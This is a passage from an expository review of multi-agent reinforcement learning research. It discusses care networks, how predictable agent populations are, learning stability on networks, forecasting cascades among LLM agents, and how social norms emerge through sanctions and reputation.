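- In *Negotiation*, two agents bargain over how to split their future rewards and can later bargain with others on behalf of their group. If two partners have agreed on 60 and 40 per cent and one of them then agrees on an even split with a newcomer, the three end up with 30, 20 and 50 per cent.

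Huang and colleagues compared four standard learning algorithms: PPO, a policy-gradient method; recurrent PPO, which adds a memory; MAPPO, which adds a critic with information about the whole game; and Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning. They also designed a curriculum that puts all agents in one group, then in increasingly random groups, and finally lets them choose. The last method used the language model GPT-4 to make plans, which a hand-written program carried out. A score of 1 equals the reward under the researchers' reference solution.

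| Method | Contract, easy | Contract, hard | Negotiation, easy | Negotiation, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PPO** | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| **Recurrent PPO** | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| **MAPPO** | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| **Rainbow** | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| **Curriculum** | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| **GPT-4 with program** | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| **Random actions** | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

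In Social Structure, the curriculum again did best among the learners and Rainbow did worst. GPT-4 scored 0.79 on the hard task. In a fourth mini-game, Exploration, agents could form ties at any time, and the environment contained all 15 resources, nine of which had to be crafted. PPO did best but scored only 0.17.

Huang and colleagues conclude that current algorithms make limited use of social structure. The clearest evidence is that the four standard learners score almost the same under contracts as under bargaining. They seem to have learned to work alone under both. Rainbow often formed large groups and still earned little, so joining a group isn't enough to earn well.

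The curriculum's intermediate scores show how hard it is to learn relations and work at the same time. In the hard version of Contract, agents scored 0.65 when the designer put them all in one group, 0.26 after practising in random groups, and 0.28 once they could choose their own groups. In the easy version, the scores were 0.97, 0.34 and 0.91. In both versions, the agents did better in the imposed group than in the groups they chose, and Huang and colleagues suspect that they forgot some of what they had learned in the first stage.

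GPT-4's higher scores don't show that it learned better relations. The researchers told it the rules and how carpenters and miners differ, which the other agents had to discover, and the hand-written program handled navigation for it. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so its scores are a poor guide to how current language models would do.

Groups varied less between runs under Contract than under Bargaining. In all three of GPT-4's runs of Contract, the largest group had four members in the easy task and eight in the hard one. Since Contract divides rewards equally, this produced perfectly equal rewards. Under Bargaining, the published averages for the easy task fit two separate pairs in two runs and a chain linking all four agents in the third. The standard learners' scores hardly varied, mainly because the learners kept getting stuck at the same low level. Huang and colleagues report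 large variation for learners in groups more generally, and say that the algorithms struggle to find stable policies.

Even in Negotiation, agents can bargain only over percentages. They can't agree that a carpenter will deliver three hammers by a certain time, or set a penalty for breaking a promise. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) describes the same restriction in earlier research on contracts between learning agents, where the designer wrote the contract and the agents bargained over a single number in it. The paper compares ways of representing a contract in a trading game with several kinds of resources.

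Language-model agents can form richer relations without a menu of contracts. In the simulations of *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026), agents developed specialised labour, personal authority and a clan-based division between centre and periphery. As the way the society produced its goods changed, relations shifted from kinship towards dependence on one another's work. But unlike carpenter and miner agents that start from random policies, language models are trained on a lot of text about clans, authority and kinship, so they may be reproducing familiar social patterns.

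## Whether relational structure makes agent populations more predictable

Relations change what agents do, but they don't necessarily make the agents easier to predict. "More predictable" could mean four different things:

- Training again from a new seed produces the same behaviour.
- Learning settles, so the agents' policies stop changing.
- Someone who knows the relations can forecast the behaviour before training starts.
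- The same relations have the same effect in another environment.

A population can pass one of these tests and fail another. Without relations, the two agents in the bridge game settled into a crossing order in every run, but which agent went first was random. Agents could also repeat the same cycle in every run, in which case the runs would match even though learning never settled.

| Experiment | Runs agree | Learning settles | Forecast from the network | Carries over |
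|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Haeri and colleagues** | Unknown, with no repeated runs reported | Reward curves only | Helping appeared as expected in the communitarian network, but an expected push in the collapsed tribal one did not | One environment |
| **Findik and colleagues** | The favoured agent crossed first in every two-agent run | Not tested | Right about who goes first, less reliable about who follows | Relations also changed behaviour in a grid world |
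| **Gao and Ventresca** | Often on roles, less often on who fills them | Assumed for the last 40% of training | No specific forecast | Partly, from Harvest to Cleanup |
| **Son and colleagues** | Unknown, with one run per graph | Not tested | Explained afterwards | Three types of graph, one game |

The forecasting column has the weakest evidence. Gao and Ventresca hypothesised that structure would produce "distinct structure-driven behaviors", a hypothesis that almost any difference between networks would confirm. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son and colleagues say their results verify a predicted effect of having many neighbours, but they derive the prediction after reporting those results.

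Agents without relations can be very easy to predict, so the claim also needs a comparison with them. In Gao and Ventresca's baseline, five agents without a network followed identical downward reward curves, ending at about 3 each in Cleanup. Relations gave agents more ways to succeed, so an observer could mispredict them in more ways.

### Predicting a role and predicting who fills it

In Cleanup, a group that earns a lot must have a cleaner, so it is easy to forecast that someone will clean but harder to forecast who. If two agents have interchangeable places in the care matrix and the environment treats them alike, an observer can't predict from the relations which of them will take a given role.

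The three clique members in the House network changed roles between runs. An observer who knew the network could predict that two would clean and one would harvest, the split Gao and Ventresca describe, but would have only a one-in-three chance of naming the harvester. In the star network, only one agent occupies the hub, and it cleaned in all five runs when agents valued their neighbours.

A correct forecast about one agent is also stronger evidence than a correct forecast about a group. If one of five agents were picked at random as the cleaner in each run, the cleaner would come from a given group of three in all five runs about 8 per cent of the time, but would be the hub in all five only about once in 3,000 times. A care network therefore helps most in predicting individuals when it distinguishes them from one another.

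The evidence that the effects of relations carry over between games comes from the Bridging Capacity Index, which tracks who collects the reward. Gao and Ventresca report that, on a given network, the three preferences rank in the same order in Harvest and Cleanup. On two of their ten networks, the cycle and the complete network, the index can't vary. The two games are also similar, since agents in both earn reward by picking apples, and the relations act directly on that reward. A harder test would use a game in which success depends on something else. Sharing brought no benefit in Willis and colleagues' mushroom game, so the effect of a relation doesn't carry over everywhere.

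### How much exploration learning needs to settle

None of these experiments tested whether learning had settled, but a mathematical theory describes when it does. It covers Q-learners that repeatedly play a payoff-table game with each neighbour and add up the payoffs. Each agent *k* keeps one value per action, with no memory of earlier play, and picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q / T_k), where Q is the action's value and T_k is the agent's exploration rate, which Weng and Lee call the temperature. With two actions valued at 1 and 0, an agent picks the better one 88 per cent of the time at T = 0.5 and 55 per cent of the time at T = 5.

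Such learners can cycle indefinitely when they explore too little. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, proved that they settle at a single point, wherever they start, if every pair of neighbours plays the same game and every agent satisfies

T_k > ½ σ ‖G‖₂.

G is the table of ties, with 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise, and ‖G‖₂ is its largest eigenvalue. If all agents have the same number of neighbours, this eigenvalue equals that number. σ measures how far neighbours' interests coincide. To compute it, one adds the two players' payoffs in each cell of the payoff table and takes the spectral norm of the resulting matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. If different pairs play different games, ‖G‖₂ is replaced by the largest number of neighbours any agent has.

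For a game with σ = 2, such as the three-action Shapley game that the researchers simulated, the exploration rate must exceed these values:

| Network | 5 agents | 15 agents | 101 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ring** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Star** | 2 | 3.7 | 10 |
| **Complete** | 4 | 14 | 100 |

A ring of agents can grow without limit and still settle at the same exploration rate. In simulations, the exploration rate at which learning settled stayed the same as rings grew, rose in proportion to the number of agents in complete networks, and rose more slowly in stars. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) had already reported the same pattern.

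Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, extended the theory to random networks. Their condition is T_k > σ ‖G‖₂, without the factor of ½. Both conditions are sufficient, so the later one is only more cautious. (The printed theorem for random networks also leaves out σ, although the lemma behind it includes it.) If any two of N agents have a tie with probability p, then with probability of at least 1 − ε

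‖G‖₂ ≤ d + √(2d(1 − p)L) + ⅔L,

where d = (N − 1)p is the expected number of neighbours and L = ln(2N/ε). For 150 agents with p = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, d is about 7.5 and the bound is 24. With a hundred times as many agents and the same d, the bound rises only to 30.

These guarantees require more exploration than agents need in practice. In a variant of rock-paper-scissors with σ = 0.2, the condition requires a rate of about 4.9 for the network of 150 agents, but simulated agents settled at rates below 2. The effect of density also appeared in a game where payoffs differed from tie to tie, which the proof doesn't cover. In networks made up of communities, those with fewer internal ties settled at lower exploration rates.

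The theory gives only limited support to the idea that relations make agents predictable. If two neighbours value each other's payoffs at a weight of w, the total in every cell of the payoff table is multiplied by 1 + w, and so is σ. Full mutual care (w = 1) therefore doubles the exploration needed to guarantee settling. If one neighbour's gain is always the other's equal loss, σ is 0 and any positive exploration is enough. Agents with shared interests can have several good outcomes, like the two crossing orders on the bridge, and may settle on any of them. To reach the single resting point that the theorem guarantees, they must act randomly enough to blur the distinction between these outcomes.

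This randomness can leave agents further from a Nash equilibrium, where no agent could gain by changing only its own behaviour. Hussain and colleagues therefore start with high exploration and gradually lower it for the agent that deviates most, stopping when learning no longer settles. This method brought agents closer to equilibrium in randomly generated games with 15 agents on a ring.

Agents with many neighbours need a higher exploration rate partly because they add up their payoffs from all neighbours, which makes their rewards larger. Another version of the condition is T_k > δ_k n_k, where T_k is the agent's exploration rate, n_k is its number of neighbours, and δ_k is the most that one neighbour's change of action can alter its reward. If the agent averaged its payoffs instead of adding them, δ_k would shrink as n_k grew, and this condition would no longer depend on density.

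The theory also doesn't explain Son and colleagues' results. With their payoffs, defecting earns 0.1 more per game whatever the neighbour does, so learners without memory would settle into a stable pattern of mostly defecting, on any graph and at any positive exploration rate. Cooperation was possible only because agents saw a neighbour's last action and could respond to it. Leonte and colleagues leave to future work any games in which the situation changes, as in Harvest.

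### Forecasting a cascade from single agents

The best evidence that a network can support a forecast comes from agents that don't learn. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, studied how four political posts spread among 1,000 agents, each run by the small language model mistral:7b. Two posts were about migration, one was about defunding the police and one was about gun rights.

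A few randomly chosen agents share the post at the start. In each round, any agent with more contacts who have shared the post than before sees it again and learns how many of the accounts it follows support it. The agent answers yes or no to sharing, and can't undo a share. The cascade ends when a round adds no new sharers. The instructions describe the agent as a user trying to maximise engagement, and it has no memory of earlier decisions.

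An agent's decision therefore depends only on the post, the number *m* of contacts that have shared it, and the total number *k* of contacts. The researchers asked the model about each combination of *m* and *k* 200 times, for 147 values of *k* up to 155, and recorded the fraction of yes answers, *f*(*m*, *k*). This took about two million queries per post.

An agent is much less likely to share a post when 2 of its 10 contacts have shared it than when 20 of 100 have, although both are a fifth. The measured probability is at most 0.01 in the first case and between 0.20 and 0.94 in the second, depending on the post. The table shows when an agent becomes more likely than not to share.

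| Contacts | Share of contacts needed | Number of contacts needed |
|---|---|---|
| **20** | 28–34% | 6–7 |
| **50** | 18–29% | 9–15 |
| **152** | 8–12% | 12–18 |

Both the percentage and the number of supporters these agents need vary across the rows, so they follow neither a fixed fraction nor a fixed count. The experiment doesn't show why, though the model may treat twenty supporters as stronger evidence than two.

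Repeated exposure widens the gap. An agent with m sharing contacts has had up to m chances to share, so the probability that it has done so is

F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) (1 − f(2, k)) … (1 − f(m, k)).

If the probability were 5 per cent at every exposure, the cumulative probability would be 10 per cent after two exposures and 64 per cent after twenty.

To forecast a whole cascade, Baumann and Starnini put F into an existing theory of spreading on networks. Let q be the probability that a randomly chosen tie leads to a sharer, and ρ₀ the share of agents that start the cascade. Then

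q = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀) Σ_k q_k A(k, q),

where q_k is the share of ties that lead to an agent with k contacts, and A(k, q) is the average probability that such an agent shares when each of its other contacts has shared with probability q. Starting from q = 0 and applying the equation repeatedly gives the point where the cascade stops. Once they had measured the response, the researchers could forecast the cascade on a new network without querying the model again, provided they had covered its numbers of contacts.

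The forecasts closely matched full simulations in the final size of the cascades and in the starting share at which a cascade tipped, meaning that it reached at least half the agents. The simulations covered two random networks, where agents had an average of two or five contacts, and a Barabási–Albert network with hubs. They included 100 cascades at each of up to 12 starting shares.

Forecasts that ignored the number of contacts did much worse. One version averaged the response over all numbers of contacts, so an agent had the same probability of sharing whether 2 of its 10 contacts had shared or 20 of its 100. On the network with hubs, this version missed the final size by an average of 17 to 38 percentage points, depending on the post, and predicted a large cascade from almost no initial sharers. Another version gave every agent the response measured with 155 contacts. It predicted large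 cascades from the smallest starting share if the response depended on the fraction of contacts who had shared, but hardly any spread if it depended on their number.

The averaged forecast is a fairly weak comparison, because it counts each value of k once, however few agents have it. On the network with hubs, the 11 per cent of agents with ten or more contacts accounted for 94 per cent of the average. Even when each value was weighted by how common it is, the error was at least 2.9 points in every case. For the post about the police, however, the cascades on both random networks were closer to the averaged forecast than to the full one.

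Knowing the network isn't enough to forecast how far a post will spread, since the tipping point on the denser random network varied by a factor of 3.5 between posts. On the sparse network, the gun-rights post jumped from 1.6 per cent of agents to about 73 per cent, while the others grew smoothly. An agent with one sharer among three contacts shared the gun-rights post with probability 0.82 and each of the others with at most 0.23. The averaged forecast, which ignores contacts, missed the jump in the gun-rights post but predicted too much spread for the others, so a single correction for the network's shape can't repair it. Its error was zero when all agents had the same number of contacts and grew as the numbers became more unequal. Forecasting therefore requires the most detailed measurements on the networks that best distinguish individuals.

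This success may not transfer to learning agents. Baumann and Starnini point out that close agreement is expected when each decision depends only on the post, m and k. A learner's response changes during training, partly because its neighbours' responses change too. One of Son and colleagues' agents might cooperate with everyone at first and later learn to retaliate, so a response measured at the start would be out of date by the end. Researchers could freeze trained agents, measure their responses and forecast how they behave together, but this would not predict which responses agents learn on a given network.

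### The same world run ten times

*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that forms from the agents' choices. Fifty language-model agents with fixed personas and growing memories could post publicly, send private messages or join groups. Nobody gave them goals or told them whom to contact. The researchers ran the simulation ten times from the same starting conditions, for about 700 hours in total.

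Thirty-two of 37 measures of the whole population were stable across runs by the researchers' criterion. In every world, agents contacted many others at first and then concentrated on a few lasting partners, with whom they were in contact for at least seven consecutive hours. Some pairs formed in more than one world. Sociable agents would pair up repeatedly by chance, so Alisch and colleagues compared the results with shuffled pairings that kept each agent's number of lasting partners. The actual pairs recurred more often than the shuffled ones.

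As with roles in Cleanup, group patterns were easier to reproduce than which agents were involved. Particular pairs recurred more often than in the shuffled baseline only in the main configuration, not with other sets of personas or other language models. They may have recurred because each persona was the same in all ten worlds. Most MARL experiments lack this continuity, since agents that start with random neural networks may share nothing between runs except their position.

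Little of this was predictable before the agents met. Similar personalities didn't predict which pairs would last. Pairs that expressed similar and unusually strong emotions in their first two hours of contact became lasting pairs 1.24 times as often as average, and those that expressed similar and unusually strong traits did so 1.30 times as often. In tests on held-out data, this signal didn't improve predictions based on how much a pair talked. Memory also changes how an agent responds. Agents given the accumulated memories of others moved about 60 per cent of the way towards the donors' behaviour. A single measurement at the start, like the one that worked for cascades, would miss such changes.

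### Training on the outcome instead

A designer who wants a predictable outcome could also reward that outcome directly, without imposing relations. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues do this in Harvest with a method called Multi-Agent Reward Prediction:

1. The agents play complete episodes.
2. A program scores each episode on a chosen measure and marks the better of two episodes.
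3. A neural network learns from these comparisons to predict a reward for each step.
4. Every agent trains on the predicted rewards, using only what it can see itself.

Suppose agents in one episode eat isolated apples too early, while those in another leave them alone and collect more in total. The comparison favours the second episode, and the network learns to give less reward for eating an isolated apple. One version of the network learns from all the agents' experience joined into one input, and the other learns from each agent's experience separately. In the separate version, a greedy agent in a good episode also counts as a good example, and the method needs many comparisons to correct such mistakes.

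The researchers used measures of total reward, equality, sustainability and peace, alone and in combination. Their agents came closer to the chosen goals than agents trained on standard rewards, and learned to hold back when apples were scarce. The researchers tested only one environment and call the work a proof of concept.

Unwelcome solutions can score well on these measures. Equality is as high when everyone collects one apple as when everyone collects a hundred. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect rewards, so a group that waited until the final steps and then took all the apples would score better than one that harvested steadily. Peace is the share of time that agents aren't out of play after a hit, so it doesn't measure how many apples they collect. Combining several measures should help.

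Whereas a designer using a care network chooses whose reward counts and then observes what the group does, a designer using this method chooses what the group should achieve and leaves open which agent does what. All agents share one reward predictor, so even a reliable group outcome wouldn't make individual roles predictable.

### The missing test

To test whether relations make learning agents more predictable, researchers would have to write down forecasts before training. They could develop a forecasting rule on one set of care networks in Cleanup, then apply it to, say, twenty networks not yet used in training. They could base the first rule on what each agent gains by cleaning.

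The forecasts should give a probability for each agent, because an observer shouldn't be certain which of several interchangeable agents will act. They can be scored by the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 if the agent acts and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If one of three interchangeable agents will harvest, giving each a probability of one third scores 0.22, while naming one with certainty scores 0.44 on average. The score therefore favours an observer who recognises that the network doesn't determine which of the three will harvest.

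Each network would need perhaps thirty runs. If a role went to a certain agent half the time, thirty runs would estimate that share to within about 18 percentage points. Training the same populations without relations would show whether the network had made them more predictable. Testing the same forecasts in a second, less similar game would show whether they carry over.

The most informative control would shuffle the relations, much as Alisch and colleagues shuffled pairs. Each agent would care about the same number of others as before, and the same number would care about it, but the ties would connect different agents. If forecasts based only on these numbers were as accurate as forecasts based on the whole network, the amount of care would explain the behaviour and the arrangement of ties would add nothing. A star network can't be used in this test because rearranging its ties would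 always change some agent's number of ties.

Gao and Ventresca's House and bipartite networks are a suitable pair, because both have two agents with three ties and three agents with two, arranged differently. When agents valued their neighbours in Harvest, the five agents' combined firing total at the end of training was 69 in the House and 28 in the bipartite network. The arrangement of ties may therefore matter, but each total is an average over only five runs, and the runs varied. Training the agents thirty times on each network would be a manageable first step.

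## What the experiments show about social norms

People follow social norms partly because of what others do and expect, so a population of agents could be perfectly predictable and still have no norms. For example, nearly everyone in a cold town wears a coat in January, but each person does so to keep warm and would carry on if the neighbours stopped.

### Norms, conventions and preferences

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), an influential account of norms, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that people follow a social norm provided they expect enough others to follow it and believe those others think they should too. Someone who queues for a bus because others do, and because those others would object to pushing in, is following a norm. If the others start to scramble, that person will too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, people's behaviour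 agrees with their normative beliefs only if they prefer to conform when others do and believe that others will.

A *convention*, such as driving on the left, depends only on the expectation about what others do. Drivers want to match the oncoming traffic for their own safety, whether or not anyone thinks they ought to. A *built-in preference* depends on neither expectation. A parent gets up at night to feed a baby without checking whether other parents do.

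The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 shows the difference. Suppose a norm follower loses 3, through guilt or an expected punishment, for defecting against a cooperator, but nothing for defecting against a defector. The table gives each agent's best choice, with its payoffs for cooperating and defecting in brackets.

| Agent | Against a cooperator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
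| **Selfish** | Defects (3, 5) | Defects (0, 1) |
| **Care weight of 0.5** | Defects (4.5, 5) | Cooperates (2.5, 1.5) |
| **Care weight of 0.8** | Cooperates (5.4, 5) | Cooperates (4, 1.8) |
| **Norm follower** | Cooperates (3, 2) | Defects (0, 1) |

Only the norm follower does best by matching its partner. Bicchieri describes this as turning a mixed-motive game into a coordination game. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then both stable, and which one the players reach depends on their expectations.

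No care weight produces this pattern with these payoffs, but a weight of 0.5 does in the earlier game with payoffs of 4, 3, 1.5 and 0. An observer who saw only that an agent matched its partners couldn't tell whether it was following a norm.

### Four tests for learning agents

In *Social Norms and Social Practices*, Lawless objects to theories, such as Bicchieri's, that define norms by individuals' attitudes and preferences. Learning agents present a more basic problem, because nobody can ask an agent that moves around a grid what it thinks others ought to do. Researchers have to infer norms by changing something and observing how the agents' behaviour changes. Bicchieri's distinctions suggest four such tests.

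| What changes | Convention | Built-in preference | Social norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The others stop complying** | The agent stops too | The agent has no reason to follow suit | The agent stops too |
| **One agent breaks the rule** | Others needn't respond | Others needn't respond | Others sanction it |
| **A newcomer arrives without the preference** | It learns the rule, because matching others pays | It doesn't acquire the rule | It learns the rule from others' conduct and sanctions |
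| **Experimenters remove the reward they imposed** | The behaviour survives | The behaviour fades | The behaviour survives while others enforce it |

For the last test, the agents must keep learning after the change. If training stops when the change is made, their policies stay fixed, and any behaviour will seem to persist. In the newcomer test, the new agent should train only on its individual reward. Otherwise, the experimenters would be giving it the preference they want to see it learn.

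A behaviour can also partly pass the last test. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* points out that people may follow a norm purely to avoid punishment, because they value following it, or for a mixture of reasons. It proposes measuring the mixture by how strongly compliance depends on outside reward.

### Helping and sanctioning in care networks

Haeri and colleagues' fast agents wouldn't pass the first test. In the collapsed authoritarian network, agents 1 and 2 trained only on the slow agent's reward. If agent 1 stopped helping, agent 2 would have more reason to help, because the slow agent would still need a push, whereas a norm follower would have less reason to help once others stopped. Similarly, when agents care about one another, one agent's cleaning is worth most when nobody else cleans. Names such as "authoritarian" and "tribal" suggest shared expectations that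 weren't part of the agents' training.

Sanctions are the obvious place to look for a norm in Gao and Ventresca's populations, but there is no record of whom the beam hit, so the second test is impossible. The researchers also didn't introduce newcomers, or set the care weights to zero and continue training. Li and colleagues' door game comes closest to a removal test, since agents kept their roles after they had almost stopped sharing rewards. But the agents reduced the sharing themselves, and nobody tested what kept the roles in place.

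The experimenters built concern for others into these agents, so helping and sanctioning can't by themselves show that a norm exists. A defender of the experiments could reply that people don't choose all their concerns either. Evolution and upbringing dispose parents to care about their children, and this doesn't prevent people from having norms. The agents also learn the pattern of enforcement, as the hub of the star did when it learned when to fire.

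Research on people gives this reply some support. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* reports that informal rules about how to punish vary substantially between societies, which suggests that people learn them. The learning may also be simpler than Bicchieri's account implies. According to *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, people tend to like familiar behaviour and dislike unexpected behaviour. They may therefore be friendly to those who do the usual thing and unfriendly to those who don't, without thinking about what others expect.

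The reply is right that a preference can come from outside and still support a norm. But agents also learn to walk towards apples, so learning alone doesn't make behaviour a norm. That depends on whether each agent enforces a rule because the others do. One could train many populations with the same care matrix and see whether some punish conduct that others allow. The care weights alone couldn't explain such differences.

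### Conventions among Q-learners

Long before the work on care networks, researchers were studying how learning agents come to share a rule. In *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning*, Sen and Airiau (2007) had each agent learn from repeated games with many members of a population instead of one fixed partner. They focused on games with several equally good solutions and asked whether the whole population would settle on one.

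*Emergence of norms in interactions with complex rewards* (2022) describes two games based on rules of the road. One is about which side to drive on, and the other is about who yields when two drivers reach a junction at the same time. Suppose two drivers each get 1 for choosing the same side and −1 for choosing different sides. If 60 per cent of the population drives on the left, a driver averages 0.2 on the left and −0.2 on the right. Learners therefore move to the left, which makes the left still more attractive. An early majority that arose by chance can become a rule for everyone in this way.

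Researchers need a threshold for deciding when a convention has emerged. In an early study, Kittock required at least 90 per cent of agents to choose the same action. At 90 per cent, two agents that meet at random choose the same action only 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

Later work restricted who could meet whom. *Norm Emergence Under Constrained Interactions in Diverse Societies* (Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau, 2008) combined such restrictions with different kinds of learners, and *Emergence of Social Norms through Collective Learning in Networked Agent Societies* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) studied agents that learn from neighbours in a network. Two conventions can persist side by side in a network. For example, an agent might have four neighbours in its own group, who all drive on the left, and one in another group, who drives on the right. It earns 4 − 1 = 3 per round by staying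 on the left and 1 − 4 = −3 by switching. Neither group has a reason to switch, although everyone would do better with a single rule.

Some of these outcomes could be predicted mathematically, unlike most of the results on care networks. In *Modeling the Emergence and Convergence of Norms*, Brooks, Iba and Sen (2011) derived predictions that agreed numerically with large simulations.

This research often uses the word "norm" for what Bicchieri would call a convention. An agent has reason to switch sides of the road if the others do, and a selfish newcomer has reason to adopt the local side, so the first and third tests should be easy to pass. But a driver on the wrong side loses reward by colliding, without anyone deciding to punish it. The junction game comes closer to a norm, because each driver would prefer the other to yield. Populations with changing members would be a more realistic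 test of how newcomers behave. *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (2020) gives Wikipedia as an example, where users come and go but build on one another's work.

### Silly rules as practice

Many human norms forbid things that do no direct harm, such as wearing the wrong colour to a funeral. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, called these *silly rules* and suggested that each breach lets people see whether their group still enforces its rules, and so whether they can rely on the important ones. In their model, groups with more silly rules had higher payoffs, provided that the rules themselves did not reduce payoffs.

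Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022) that silly rules also give agents practice. They used the game in which eating a forbidden berry changes the colour an agent appears to others. One of the 24 kinds of berry was poisonous. A berry was normally worth 4, but starting 100 steps after an agent ate a poisonous one, berries were worth only 1 to it. Some populations had no rules, some had a rule against the poisonous berry, and some had both that rule and one against a harmless berry.

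Agents without rules never learned to avoid the poisonous berry, because the harm came too long after they ate it. Where the berry was taboo, agents that ate it were hit by another agent much sooner, and they learned to leave it alone. These groups also earned more in the end, even after subtracting the losses from punishment. Adding the silly rule raised earnings further, but only in the middle of training. When training was divided into ten successive periods, the advantage was significant in the fourth, fifth and sixth, but only in the fourth and fifth after correcting for the ten comparisons.

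Enforcement takes practice because agents have to learn to recognise offenders, chase them and aim. An agent gains 15 for hitting a marked agent and loses 20 for hitting an unmarked one, so firing increases its reward on average only if more than 57 per cent of the agents it hits are offenders. The skills of enforcement are the same for every rule, whereas compliance requires learning to avoid a particular berry. Forbidding a second berry gives agents more offenders to practise on early in training, and better enforcement then makes it easier to learn which berries to avoid.

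If this is right, groups that punish more at first should suffer less poisoning later. The correlation between early punishment and later poisoning was strong (−0.79) among the 15 populations with one rule, but weaker (−0.39) and not statistically significant among the 15 with two. Köster and colleagues then took agents out of their groups and put each in a room with only a berry or a marked agent. Agents that had trained with the silly rule were quicker to fire at the marked agent and more likely to leave the poisonous berry. This is better evidence of what individual agents had learned, because the rest of the group was not there to influence them.

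In their 2020 version of the study, Köster and colleagues also varied the size of the group, the number of kinds of berry and the delay before the poison worked. The silly rule tended to help more when the poison was harder to identify and in larger groups, although groups of eight benefited more than groups of nine or ten.

Compliance with the silly rule does well on the tests. The berry is harmless, so agents have no reason to avoid it except that others punish those who eat it. Enforcement does less well, because the experimenters chose the rules, marked the offenders and supplied the reward for hitting them. Without that reward, the shooter would lose 20 with every hit, and agents in the populations without rules quickly stopped firing. Köster and colleagues compare their arrangement to medieval Iceland, where a "law speaker" declared acts unlawful and private citizens enforced the law.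 They acknowledge that they haven't shown how the rules or the motive to punish would arise.

### Learning what the group punishes

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, left the content of the rules open. Their agents learned it from one another as follows:

1. Whenever one agent has another within range of its beam, a public record stores what it saw and whether it fired.
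2. Each agent trains its own classifier, a neural network that predicts from this record whether the group would punish what the agent now sees.
3. An agent earns a bonus for firing when its classifier predicts punishment, and pays a penalty twice as large for firing when it doesn't.
4. The agents learn from this extra reward and from their individual rewards at the same time.

In one game, 16 agents could replant berry patches in red, green or blue. The more patches a colour had, the faster its berries grew. Half the agents got double reward from red berries and half from green, and none preferred blue. Agents took on the colour they had last planted and could turn grey after eating, so others could often recognise free riders and agents that planted a different colour.

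The table shows the relative reward for each half of the group, assuming that growth is proportional to a colour's share of the patches and that an ordinary berry is worth 1.

| Field | Agents that prefer red | Agents that prefer green |
|---|---|---|
| **Even mixture** | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| **All blue** | 1 | 1 |
| **All red** | 2 | 1 |
| **All green** | 1 | 2 |

Any single colour is better for everyone than a mixture, but each half of the agents prefers a different colour. Blue is worse than red for one half and no better for the other.

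Over 20 runs, groups with the classifier planted more of a single colour and earned more, even after losses from punishment. Some groups settled on blue because agents happened to plant blue early on and fired at those who planted nothing. The classifiers then learned to label blue planters as approved, and the habit spread. People can also maintain norms that none of them would have chosen.

Agents with the classifier made about as many hits as agents without it, so the gain came from a change in whom they hit. Vinitsky and colleagues calculated that the classifier increased the risk of being hit for free riding or planting the second most common colour, relative to the risk for planting the dominant colour.

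A second game, based on Cleanup, had two kinds of pollution, and apples grew only if agents concentrated on cleaning up one kind. In this game, the researchers removed parts of the design and did ten runs for each change. Agents that learned only from sanctions they had seen themselves still did better than ordinary learners, but worse than agents with access to the full public record. In the main experiments, the classifiers stopped learning after 50 million steps. When they continued to learn, earnings rose sharply at first and then fell. One possible reason is that once nobody breaks a rule, the classifier gets no more examples of breaches and can no longer identify what to punish.

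These populations come closest to having norms. They enforced rules that the researchers hadn't written, and different groups enforced different ones. The researchers did build in a bonus for punishing along with the group, but unlike a care weight, the bonus left open what to punish. Vinitsky and colleagues didn't test newcomers or remove the bonus after training. One could test newcomers by putting identical untrained agents, without the bonus, into a blue group and a red group. If each learned to plant the local colour because it risked punishment otherwise, the group would have passed its rule to the newcomer.

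### Reputation and indirect reciprocity

Agents can also enforce a rule by withholding help. Under *indirect reciprocity*, an agent that helps others earns a good reputation, and third parties then help it. *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026) tested this with 500 Q-learners that met at random to play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent saw its own reputation and its partner's. A central judge then updated the reputations according to one of five rules.

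| Judging rule | Cooperates with good partner | Defects against good partner | Cooperates with bad partner | Defects against bad partner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stern Judging** | Good | Bad | Bad | Good | Cooperation |
| **Simple Standing** | Good | Bad | Good | Good | Cooperation |
| **Image Score** | Good | Bad | Good | Bad | Defection |
| **Shunning** | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad | Defection |
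| **All Bad** | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad | Defection |

Both successful rules let an agent refuse to help a bad partner without losing its own good reputation. Image Score gives a bad reputation to any agent that refuses, so it penalises agents for enforcing the norm. Shunning is harsher, because any agent that meets a bad partner gets a bad reputation whatever it does. If half the population has a bad reputation, half of all agents will get one in the next round simply because of whom they meet.

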